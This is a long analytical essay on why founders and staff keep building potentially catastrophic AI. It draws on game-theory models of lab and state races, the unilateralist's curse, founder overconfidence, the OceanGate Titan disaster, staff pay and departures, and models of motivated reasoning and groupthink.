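Much of the recent argument about these games concerns governments, mostly those of the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. They say that a system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want America to race usually assume superintelligence would be, could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. They add that a rival who saw such a system coming might attack first. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify what the other was doing.

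*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if a rival's failure would kill you as surely as your own, waiting doesn't protect you. The danger therefore doesn't affect the decision, and both sides race however large the catastrophe would be.

In the two-lab game, this is right only if the founder assumes that the rival will race whatever she does. Suppose the rival is certain to race, and the risk of extinction is 25 per cent whether one lab races or both do. Racing gives the founder 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.563, and pausing gives her 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. At a risk of 90 per cent, the figures are 0.075 and 0.05. Racing gives her 50 per cent more than pausing at any risk below 100 per cent, so she can ignore the danger. But if the rival would pause when she does, racing at a 90 per cent risk gives her 0.10 and pausing gives her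 0.80.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make room for both possibilities. Their model, which is also about two states, puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. It lets the cost of losing control exceed the benefit of winning. Depending on that cost, on how far ahead the leader is and on how much the winner gains, four kinds of outcome are stable:

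- Both states pause, because catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- Both would pause if each trusted the other, and otherwise both race.
- The leader pauses while the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

Both sides are most likely to race when they are nearly level. This is discouraging for the American labs, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or when neither side is sure it could win. The paper has not been peer reviewed. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the work, the Chair Ethics and AI group at KU Leuven says that the model doesn't predict a pause, and that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worthwhile.

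These results apply only partly to companies. A lab doesn't have to fear an airstrike from its competitor, and several of the leading labs answer to the same government, which could enforce a joint pause. The people who run a state may worry more about losing a war than about a small chance of human extinction, but a lab founder who would survive a rival's victory, and probably stay rich, has a much better reason to hold back.

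### An experiment on falling behind

Game theory shows what a consistent player would do, but real people may act differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple AI race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved her forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved her forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

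A player who won or tied risked a setback. The risk was proportional to how often she had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a player who chose the unsafe option half the time would face a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent one, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

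An opponent's last move did predict unsafe choices. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, for a player who was level with her opponent and had just played safe. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them much.

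The participants were also playing for money. People who take an unsafe option at a 90 per cent cap when they might lose some winnings may behave very differently when they might die. The risk was private, so a reckless player could ruin only her own result, whereas a lab that loses the race still faces death if the winner's AI kills everyone. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would keep racing when they risked killing everyone, but it suggests that one lab's careless release could lead to careless releases elsewhere. If so, a pause that depends on trust would be fragile.

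### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that won't pause unless it is well ahead is acting as if it were in one of the first two games, in which it is a mistake to pause while a rival races. But Anthropic chose to change its policy, and the change showed every other lab that Anthropic was less likely to stop, which in a stag hunt makes the others less willing to stop too.

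Anthropic later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post on techtrenches.dev. The writer called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, though, an honest player would naturally offer a conditional promise, and an outsider can't tell whether the player making it is honest.

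By the autumn, many people in the industry were asking to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei took up the phrase "Pacing the Frontier" from an open letter by frontier-lab employees. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown would let companies take that time without giving up commercial advantage.

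The evaluators matter most in a stag hunt, because they could give each lab a reason to believe that the others were holding back. They would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab would want to race even if it knew that its rivals had paused. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger can rise if labs learn how close their rivals are, so the evaluators would do better to report on safety and keep capabilities confidential.

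The other leaders answered within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in a single Saturday, even if it hurt growth. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Altman and Musk were among those who agreed that development needed to slow down. They listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

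Zuckerberg was less willing. In an August essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that in September he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models. His refusal gives the other labs reason to doubt that everyone would pause, although Meta could undermine a joint pause only if it could catch up while the leaders waited.

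These statements are weak evidence of what the labs would do, because it is easy to say that everyone should slow down. But they make it harder for the leaders to use the replaceability argument. Once several heads of labs have said publicly that they would prefer to slow down together, none of them can take for granted that all the others will go on regardless. A lab that relies on the argument has to explain why it doesn't believe the statements, or name a rival that hasn't agreed.

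On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for rules that would bind their competitors. OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety would not fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic's Amodei argued that voluntary steps were not enough and that only a law could make everyone comply, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported. People who think they are in a prisoner's dilemma would probably ask for enforcement, but so might people in a stag hunt who don't trust their rivals.

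Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Someone who relied entirely on the replaceability argument would have no reason to stop even then, since others would build it anyway. His position must therefore rest partly on a belief that Anthropic can make the danger small, which is a belief about the technology rather than about his rivals. He denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but Coxon reported that people at Anthropic thought they had to get there first.

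The companies' actual agreement is much narrower than the calls to slow down. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here simply means AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by a committee of each company's board by the same date. None of those milestones limits how fast a company may develop more powerful models. Amodei wrote that the White House had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which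 might help to build trust but doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

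## Who starts a lab, who joins and who leaves

The argument that somebody else will build AI anyway is strongest once somebody else has begun. It explains less about the founders of the earliest labs, who had few rivals or none. But an industry needs very few founders, so even if most people who understood the danger would refuse to build AI, the handful who were willing could start the industry without having reasoned badly.

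### The most hopeful founder decides

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study cases in which any one of several people can go ahead with a project that affects everyone, whatever the others think. Each of the *N* people in their model cares only about the common good. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

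1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and people's errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But the most favourable estimate determines the outcome, and the more people there are, the further above the truth that estimate tends to be.

Suppose that 20 people could each found an AI lab, and that the true risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent. Their independent estimates are centred on that figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each founds a lab only if her estimate is below 10 per cent. Each has a 9 per cent chance of estimating that low, but the chance that at least one does is about 85 per cent. With five possible founders it would be 38 per cent, and with 50 it would be 99 per cent. Those who do found labs would put the risk at about 4 per cent on average, so an outsider who met only them would be badly misled about what the original 20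 thought.

The effect is smaller than in the example if the estimates aren't independent. People interested in AI read the same books and talk to one another. If these shared influences accounted for half the variance in the estimates, the chance that at least one lab is started would fall from 85 per cent to about 50 per cent.

A founder who knew about the curse could allow for it by asking how far to trust her low estimate when 19 equally informed people had looked at the same question and stayed out. If she could see all 20 estimates, she would almost never go ahead, because their average would usually be within a few points of the truth. She could also defer to a majority vote while keeping her own opinion, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They give the example of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research,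 which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

A vote among the heads of today's labs would be less reliable. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only people capable of a project can vote on it, the vote leaves out those who never became capable because they thought the project was a bad idea. In the example, most of the people who thought AI was too dangerous to build would have no lab and therefore no vote. The curse also applies to a joint pause, which a single lab can spoil if it underestimates the danger.

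Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour deference, because a good deal of progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this point to defend acting alone. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures. The historical record also can't include a mistake that killed everyone, so it is a poor guide to projects that could do so.

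The model fits the first lab better than the later ones, because each new lab gives the next founder a rival to worry about. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war came, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which went on to finish the bomb.

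### Founders who expect to beat the odds

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who really understood the threat from superintelligence didn't start AI companies. The founders, they write, had managed to convince themselves that everything would be fine. They find it unsurprising when the head of a start-up overestimates her chances, because people who do so are more likely to try.

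New business owners are optimistic about their own chances. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a survey of 2,994 Americans who had started or bought a business, typically about a year earlier. Of these owners, 81 per cent put their odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33 per cent put them at 10 in 10. Only 39 per cent gave odds of at least 7 in 10 to "any business like yours". When each owner's two answers were compared, 68 per cent had rated their own chances higher than those of similar businesses, and 5 per cent had rated them lower. Owners with little preparation were as optimistic as those with a lot. Earlier studies had found that half or more of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

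The survey came after people had committed themselves, so it can't show how optimistic they were when they decided. Cooper and colleagues suspect that some of the confidence came later, since people tend to exaggerate an option's attractions once they have chosen it.

An experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), tested the decision to enter a market more directly. Players chose at the same time whether to enter a market with a fixed number of profitable places. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so the group as a whole lost money if more than five entrants missed out on a profitable place. More people entered in rounds where the ranking depended on skill at a quiz or puzzles than in rounds where it depended on chance. This difference was much larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill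 would count, apparently because they forgot that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason. Most entrants expected to make money while the group as a whole lost it.

A founder who is sure she can build superintelligence has more reason to fear it than one who expects to fail, so overconfidence about profits doesn't make founders underestimate the danger of AI. The volunteers in the experiment are more like founders who think that AI labs in general are dangerous but that their own will be careful. Each of these founders is competing with others who had the same idea.

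### A founder who died in his own submersible

Founders may not be careful even when their own lives are at stake. Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, died with four other people in June 2023 when his submersible, the Titan, imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had given Rush an itemised report of his safety concerns years earlier. According to BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, Rush replied at a meeting that he had "no desire to die" and thought this was "one of the safest things I will ever do". The company fired Lochridge immediately after the meeting. CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion* reported that OceanGate sued him when he complained to a federal agency in 2018, and that he withdrew the complaint because of the strain of the legal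 battle. Tony Nissen, the former engineering director, told investigators that he had refused to pilot the vessel and had told Rush, "I'm not getting in it" (Fortune, 2024). According to LBC, when a contractor raised concerns in 2022, a director replied, "you don't have an explorer mindset".

OceanGate also had warnings from the vessel itself. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) describes monitoring data from the 2022 expedition that the company should have analysed and acted on. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticises the company's engineering and its analysis of such data. According to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, the Coast Guard's board concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to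 the deaths of the other four people aboard, and that he might have faced criminal charges had he lived. Rush's willingness to board the Titan strongly suggests that he trusted it, but is very poor evidence that it was safe.

Unlike the heads of AI labs, Rush denied the danger. Like Midgley, he did not believe that his work could kill him, so he is an example of overconfidence rather than of the full puzzle. His staff were also in a different position from AI researchers. Nissen could protect himself by staying out of the submersible, but an AI researcher who resigns is still exposed to whatever her old lab builds. Fear for her own life therefore gives her much less reason to leave, unless she thinks leaving will lower the risk.

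Markets don't reliably remove reckless companies. OceanGate suspended operations after its Titan submersible imploded, but *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that cutting corners often helps companies compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still among the largest in their industries. If an AI lab's mistake killed everyone, no careful competitor would be left to replace it.

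### What staff earn and what leaving costs

A lab needs thousands of employees, so a few unusually hopeful people are not enough to run one, but it can still hire enough staff if most qualified people refuse. If 100,000 people could do the work and 95 per cent refused, the remaining 5,000 would be enough to staff OpenAI, which had about 4,000 employees at the start of 2026.

OpenAI's pay also makes its job offers very attractive. Its stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, which Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls the highest figure for any technology start-up in history. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts it at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. The stock was worth 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with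 an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies. A few very large grants could raise the average, so the typical employee may get much less. In August 2025 the company also gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses of several million dollars each, according to Calcalist.

Employees usually receive shares gradually, a process called vesting, and lose whatever has not vested when they leave. Many start-ups give no shares to people who leave within the first year. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains that OpenAI dropped that rule and that its shares are much easier to sell than those of an ordinary start-up. A new employee who regrets joining can therefore leave with some shares after a few months, though she still gives up all her future grants. Coxon gave up more, because none of his Anthropic shares had vested.

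Jones's formulas give a sense of how much risk this money could justify. If a researcher spends $200,000 a year and has a risk aversion of 2, one year's $1.5 million, spread over the next 40 years, would make up for an added 0.5 per cent chance of death, ignoring tax. High pay can therefore keep a worried researcher in her job, but only if she thinks her own work raises her chance of death by less than that.

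The listing made thousands of Anthropic employees rich, so more money should matter less to them, and the worried ones should find it easier to leave. If few of the worried ones leave even after selling their shares, money was probably not their main reason for staying.

### Who left, and what they objected to

NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous two years. The table combines that list with accounts from Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) and the syndicated NDTV article on why people keep building AI.

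| Researcher | Left | What the researcher objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company was investing too little in controlling future systems |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2024 | He no longer trusted the leadership to manage superintelligent systems |
| William Saunders, OpenAI | 2024 | The company's culture made thorough safety testing difficult |
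| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | He gave no specific reason, but wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values govern actions |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT, and its potential for manipulating users |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | 2026 | He left after the company signed a Pentagon deal permitting "killer drones" |

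NDTV also reports that Ilya Sutskever, who led the same OpenAI team as Leike, left in 2024 over disagreements about safety research, but it doesn't quote him on his reasons.

Most of these objections are about how a particular company behaved. Hitzig's has little to do with extinction, and nobody in the table gave fear of being killed as the reason for leaving. Someone who leaves because her employer neglects safety may be willing to build AI at a company that doesn't. Some departures over safety have led to new labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing concerns about its governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, and Sutskever went on to found Safe Superintelligence.

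### What departures do to those who stay

Resignations can lower the average level of worry among a lab's staff even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 900 of a lab's 1,000 staff put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other 100 put it at 50 per cent. The average is 14 per cent. If half of the more worried group resign and the lab replaces them with people who say 10 per cent, the average falls to 12 per cent. If all 100 resign and are replaced in the same way, it falls to 10 per cent. Senior people who leave, as Leike and Sutskever did, also take their influence over the lab's plans with them, so the lab may lose more than the average shows.

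Moves between labs can change how worried each lab's staff are on average without changing the average across the industry. Suppose that the average estimate of the risk at Anthropic is 30 per cent, and that a researcher who says 20 per cent moves there from a lab where the average is 14. Her estimate is above the average at the lab she leaves and below the average at the one she joins, so both averages fall. Over time, such moves would also concentrate the most worried people in a few labs. Coxon described a difference of this kind between OpenAI and Anthropic.

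The syndicated article on NDTV predicts that, unless something changes, people who quit over safety will "simply be replaced". OpenAI's pay is probably high enough to fill the vacancies. But a resignation can make the people who remain more outspoken. Nolan observed that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Their endorsement shows that they were willing to voice their worry and stay, but not that they had become more worried.

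### Founders who were already afraid

If labs selected people simply for thinking that AI was safe, their founders would be among the least worried people in the field. Zuckerberg and Meta fit that prediction, but Altman, Musk and Amodei do not. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before or around the time they founded OpenAI. Marks's remark that more senior staff are more concerned also counts against this explanation, since senior staff have usually had the most time and money to leave.

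Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these people repeated the arguments without taking them in. They recall that anyone who spoke seriously about the danger in 2015 got "the sort of puzzled look that many humans fear worse than death". That reaction would have favoured people who could mention the danger lightly. This may be part of the explanation, but if founding a lab is proof that someone never understood the danger, no founder could count as a counterexample.

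A simpler possibility is that people are selected for how much risk they will tolerate. Suppose that 20 possible founders all put the risk at 25 per cent but differ in the highest risk they would accept. If those limits average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, each person has about a 7 per cent chance of accepting a 25 per cent risk. The chance that at least one of the 20 accepts it and founds a lab is still about 75 per cent. Anyone who does is as worried as those who stay out. The unnamed co-founder in Harris's story, who would accelerate despite a 20 per cent chance of extinction, would be an example if the story is true.

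It is less clear whether founders have an unusual taste for risk. Older studies of ordinary entrepreneurs found little sign of one. Grieco and Hogarth suggest that people seek out uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, which requires neither a general love of risk nor overconfidence. They report a market-entry experiment that supports this. A researcher who behaves this way might accept a 10 per cent chance of death from AI, which she knows well, but refuse the same chance on a mountain.

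Selection could also depend on how people see their own effect. A founder may think that AI is very dangerous and that she would handle it better than anyone else, just as most of the owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey thought they would do better than similar businesses. This explanation fits the fearful founders best. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Coxon reported that people at Anthropic believed no one else would act responsibly. It could also explain why senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior staff, if a sense of mission drew the founders while good pay and interesting work drew many later recruits.

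These kinds of founder would react differently to bad news. If new evidence raised the estimated risk from 5 per cent to 30, a founder who went ahead only because she thought the risk was below 10 per cent should stop, while one who would accept 40 per cent should carry on. A founder who believes that hers is the only careful lab may try harder to win, because the danger she thinks she is preventing now looks greater.

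## Motivated reasoning about danger in one's own work

Critics suspect motivated reasoning when people at AI labs hold beliefs that are both pleasant and profitable for them. For example, a founder may believe that hers is the only careful lab, or an engineer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe may fall just below the level at which he would feel obliged to resign.

Suppose a researcher tells a journalist that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though the evidence she has seen supports 20 per cent. This is motivated reasoning only if she believes what she says and would believe something more alarming if her salary and peace of mind didn't depend on it. She may instead have made an honest mistake that she would have made in any other job. If the explanation is selection, she already believed the lower number when she applied. If she is lying, she believes the higher number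 and might admit it to a friend. Coxon's claim that executives sound more frightened in private than in public therefore suggests careful speech rather than self-deception.

A person's own choices can give them a motive for self-deception. *Priors and Desires* gives the example of someone deciding whether to have a picnic. The weather matters to her only if she goes, so she has no motive to deceive herself about it until she has chosen the picnic. If she is an optimist, she then becomes more confident that it will be sunny. Similarly, a student could judge the danger of AI fairly, accept a job at a lab, and only then have a motive to believe the danger is smaller.

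### Workers who come to think a dangerous job is safe

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled workers who deceive themselves about danger. Economists usually treat a belief only as a guide to decisions, so a more accurate belief can never make anyone worse off. Akerlof and Dickens assumed that beliefs also cause pleasure and pain. A rational worker who knows the true risk may then still choose a comforting belief, as Molnar and Loewenstein explain in *Thoughts and Players*. It happens in four steps:

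1. She takes a hazardous job because it pays more, knowing the risk.
2. The thought of an accident frightens her, and she can't yet do much to prevent one.
3. She persuades herself that the job is safe, and the fear goes away.
4. Safety equipment that is well worth its price becomes available, but she doesn't buy it because she no longer believes in the danger.

An invented example shows how self-deception could leave a worker better off. Each year she has a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost her $100,000, and fearing it is as bad for her as losing $5,000. No protection exists in the first year, but in the second she can spend $2,000 on equipment that removes both the risk and the fear. If she acknowledges the danger, she bears the fear in the first year and buys the equipment in the second, a total burden of $7,000. If she deceives herself, she feels no fear in either year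 but refuses the equipment, so she bears an expected loss of $5,000 in the second. The first year's risk is the same either way, so self-deception leaves her $2,000 better off. If the equipment had been available from the start, self-deception would have left her $3,000 a year worse off. People therefore have most reason to deny a danger when they can't yet do anything about it.

Fear can be unpleasant enough to affect what people do. Molnar and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which some people waiting for an electric shock chose to take a stronger one right away rather than keep waiting. An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, instead describes the discomfort in the model as the unease people feel after making a choice and giving up the alternatives. That version could apply to a researcher who isn't afraid of dying but would hate to think she had chosen harmful work.

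Many workers, however, know that their jobs are dangerous. Econlib reports a study of 496 workers in which 24 per cent of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100 per cent in the most hazardous ones, such as logging. *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer* (Robinson, 1988) found that workers' assessments of their exposure to hazards corresponded closely to an objective index of cancer risk. Exposed workers were also more likely to quit and more willing to vote for a union. These findings are evidence against complete denial, but workers who call their jobs dangerous may still underestimate the danger.

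The first two steps fit many AI researchers. Coxon had read about the danger at school before he worked at OpenAI, and nobody yet knows how to protect themselves from a misaligned superintelligence. The third step does not fit Hubinger, Marks and others who say openly that AI could kill everyone. Marks also says that more senior staff are more concerned, whereas if fear gradually turned into denial, the people who had been at a lab longest should be the calmest.

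The fourth step is harder to apply, because no researcher can protect only herself. The equivalent of safety equipment would be more safety research, a joint slowdown or a binding law. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules in November 2026, so they did not refuse all protection. OpenAI, Google and Meta had earlier opposed California's Senate Bill 1047. Their opposition looks more like the worker turning down the equipment, but a company can have many reasons for opposing a particular law.

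A factory worker who deceives herself about danger also risks her own injury. A junior AI researcher who does the same may hardly change her own chance of survival, because her work has so little effect on the overall risk. Self-deception could harm a chief executive much more, since his decisions do affect that risk. On this reasoning, junior staff would deceive themselves more than their bosses do, which is at least consistent with what Marks observed at Anthropic.

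### How denial spreads through a team

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people on a joint project who must each decide whether to face the same bad news. They look forward to the project's success or dread its failure, and each can accept the news and stop, or ignore it and carry on. If one of them will be hurt by her colleagues' denial, the truth becomes more painful to her, so she has more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

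Let *q* be the chance, before any news arrives, that the project is good. If everyone works on it, it is worth *θ*H to each member when it is good and *θ*L when it is bad, where *θ*L is negative if the project does harm. A share *α* of each member's result depends on her own work, and the remaining 1 − *α* on her colleagues'. A team can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − *q*) × (*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*L),

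provided that hope and dread matter to its members neither too little nor too much. The right-hand side is the harm that colleagues who carry on with a bad project do to each member. The left-hand side is the chance that the project is bad, multiplied by how much worse a bad project is than a good one.

One example is a lab team of five in which *q* is 0.9, *θ*H is 10, *θ*L is −20 and *α* is 0.2. The left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 16, so the condition holds. The effort of carrying on lowers each member's payoff by 1, and feelings about the future count 0.3 times as much as the future itself. A member who denies bad news remembers that she tends to do so, so she is only 90 per cent confident that the project is good. When the news is bad, her total payoff is as follows.

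| | She accepts the news and stops | She denies it and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues accept it and stop | 0 | −2.4 |
| Her colleagues deny it and carry on | −20.8 | −18.9 |

If her colleagues stop, denial gives her 2.6 units of false hope, but she loses 1 to effort and 4 to damage from her own work, so she does better to face the facts. If her colleagues carry on, they will do her 16 units of damage whatever she believes, and knowing this adds 4.8 of dread. Joining them replaces that dread with 2.1 of false hope, a gain of 6.9, which is more than the 5 she loses to effort and extra damage. All five would be far better off if they all stopped, but none of them gains by facing the facts alone.

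In this model, denial spreads only where it does harm, and most easily where people have few ways to escape that harm, as in AI, where resigning doesn't remove the danger. It spreads even though nobody copies colleagues they think know better or puts pressure on dissenters. Where colleagues' optimism helps, as it may in a sports team, their denial makes bad news less bad and so easier to accept.

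The mortgage crisis of 2008 offers some evidence of collective self-deception. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of home purchases by managers who turned mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they were probably not lying about the market. But selection could also explain their behaviour, since people who are optimistic about house prices may be drawn to the mortgage business.

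Senior people at Anthropic discuss the bad news in public, so complete denial describes the company poorly. Bénabou also finds that subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders affect them more than they affect their leaders. If so, worried leaders at Anthropic should make their staff more realistic. Bénabou's model may fit narrower beliefs better, such as the belief that a lab will notice a misaligned system in time. It is also a reason to protect dissenters before any bad news arrives, because by the time someone like OceanGate's Lochridge speaks up, everyone else may prefer not to listen.

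### Experiments on people with a stake in the answer

In several experiments Bénabou describes, people believed what suited them even when they were paid to be accurate. Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2010) gave people several rounds of accurate information about how their IQ ranked against other participants', and asked them to estimate their rank after each round. In both studies, people adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so it seems to come from caring about the answer. Some people paid to avoid learning their exact score.

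Mayraz (2011) assigned people to be buyers or sellers and asked them to predict the future price at which they would trade. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though they earned money for accuracy. Because Mayraz assigned the roles, selection can't explain the difference, which makes the experiment better evidence of motivated reasoning than any comparison between people who chose their own jobs.

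Even a moderate bias of this kind could have a large effect over time. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20 per cent estimate of the risk from AI. She then sees five alarming results, each twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and five equally strong reassuring ones. Her estimate should still be 20 per cent. If she gives the alarming results only half their proper weight in log odds, it falls to about 4 per cent. She would probably feel that she had been fair, because she took every result into account.

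No published experiment appears to have tested AI lab staff for motivated reasoning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, divided into safety researchers, academics and people in industry, about which arguments and objections they found persuasive. A difference between such groups can't show that a job changed anyone's mind, because people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe. A more informative study would ask people for their estimates of the risk when they apply to a lab and again two years later, and compare those the lab hired with similar applicants it turned down.

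### Convenient beliefs for people who admit the danger

People who say that AI could kill them may still believe the risk is lower than their evidence suggests, which makes it easier to carry on. *Wishful Thinking* models people as overestimating the chance of pleasant outcomes, but finding self-deception harder the more it conflicts with what they know. A researcher whose evidence supports a 30 per cent risk of death might therefore find it impossible to believe the risk is zero but quite easy to believe it is 14 per cent. If she thinks her work is justified only when the risk is below 15 per cent, that change is enough for her to keep her job with a clear conscience.

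Someone who works at an AI lab may not feel less afraid after lowering her estimate of the probability of disaster. Molnar and Loewenstein report that fear depends heavily on how bad an outcome would be and very little on how likely it is. A lower estimate would therefore help her justify her work more than it would calm her.

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the labs' risk estimates with that of a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of running into obstacles at 20 per cent "at worst". To them, this sounds like a number people give when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. They may be right about some speakers, but they already think the true risk is far higher, and readers who don't will find the comparison less persuasive.

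The figures don't show an obvious bias towards reassurance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hubinger's figure is at least twice that. If working at a lab lowered everyone's estimate, insiders should give lower figures than outsiders. But people who are unusually worried may be more likely to join Anthropic or to state a figure in public, which could hide a bias.

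Confidence in a particular safety plan is another convenient belief. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that heads of labs become attached to a high-level idea that is supposed to make the engineering problems trivial. They compare this to Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and heart disease despite evidence against it. Someone with a favourite plan can accept every argument that superintelligence is dangerous and still feel safe. From outside, this looks much the same as sincere confidence in a good plan, so it matters whether the person can say in advance what result would make them abandon the plan.

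People can also find reasons for a decision after they have made it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this of AI researchers who say they have to build superintelligence because China otherwise will. They write that OpenAI's people did not give that reason when it began. Altman's 2015 email partly supports them, since the rival he named was Google. They add that anyone who thought it would be horrible for either the researchers or China to build superintelligence would at least raise the idea of an international treaty.

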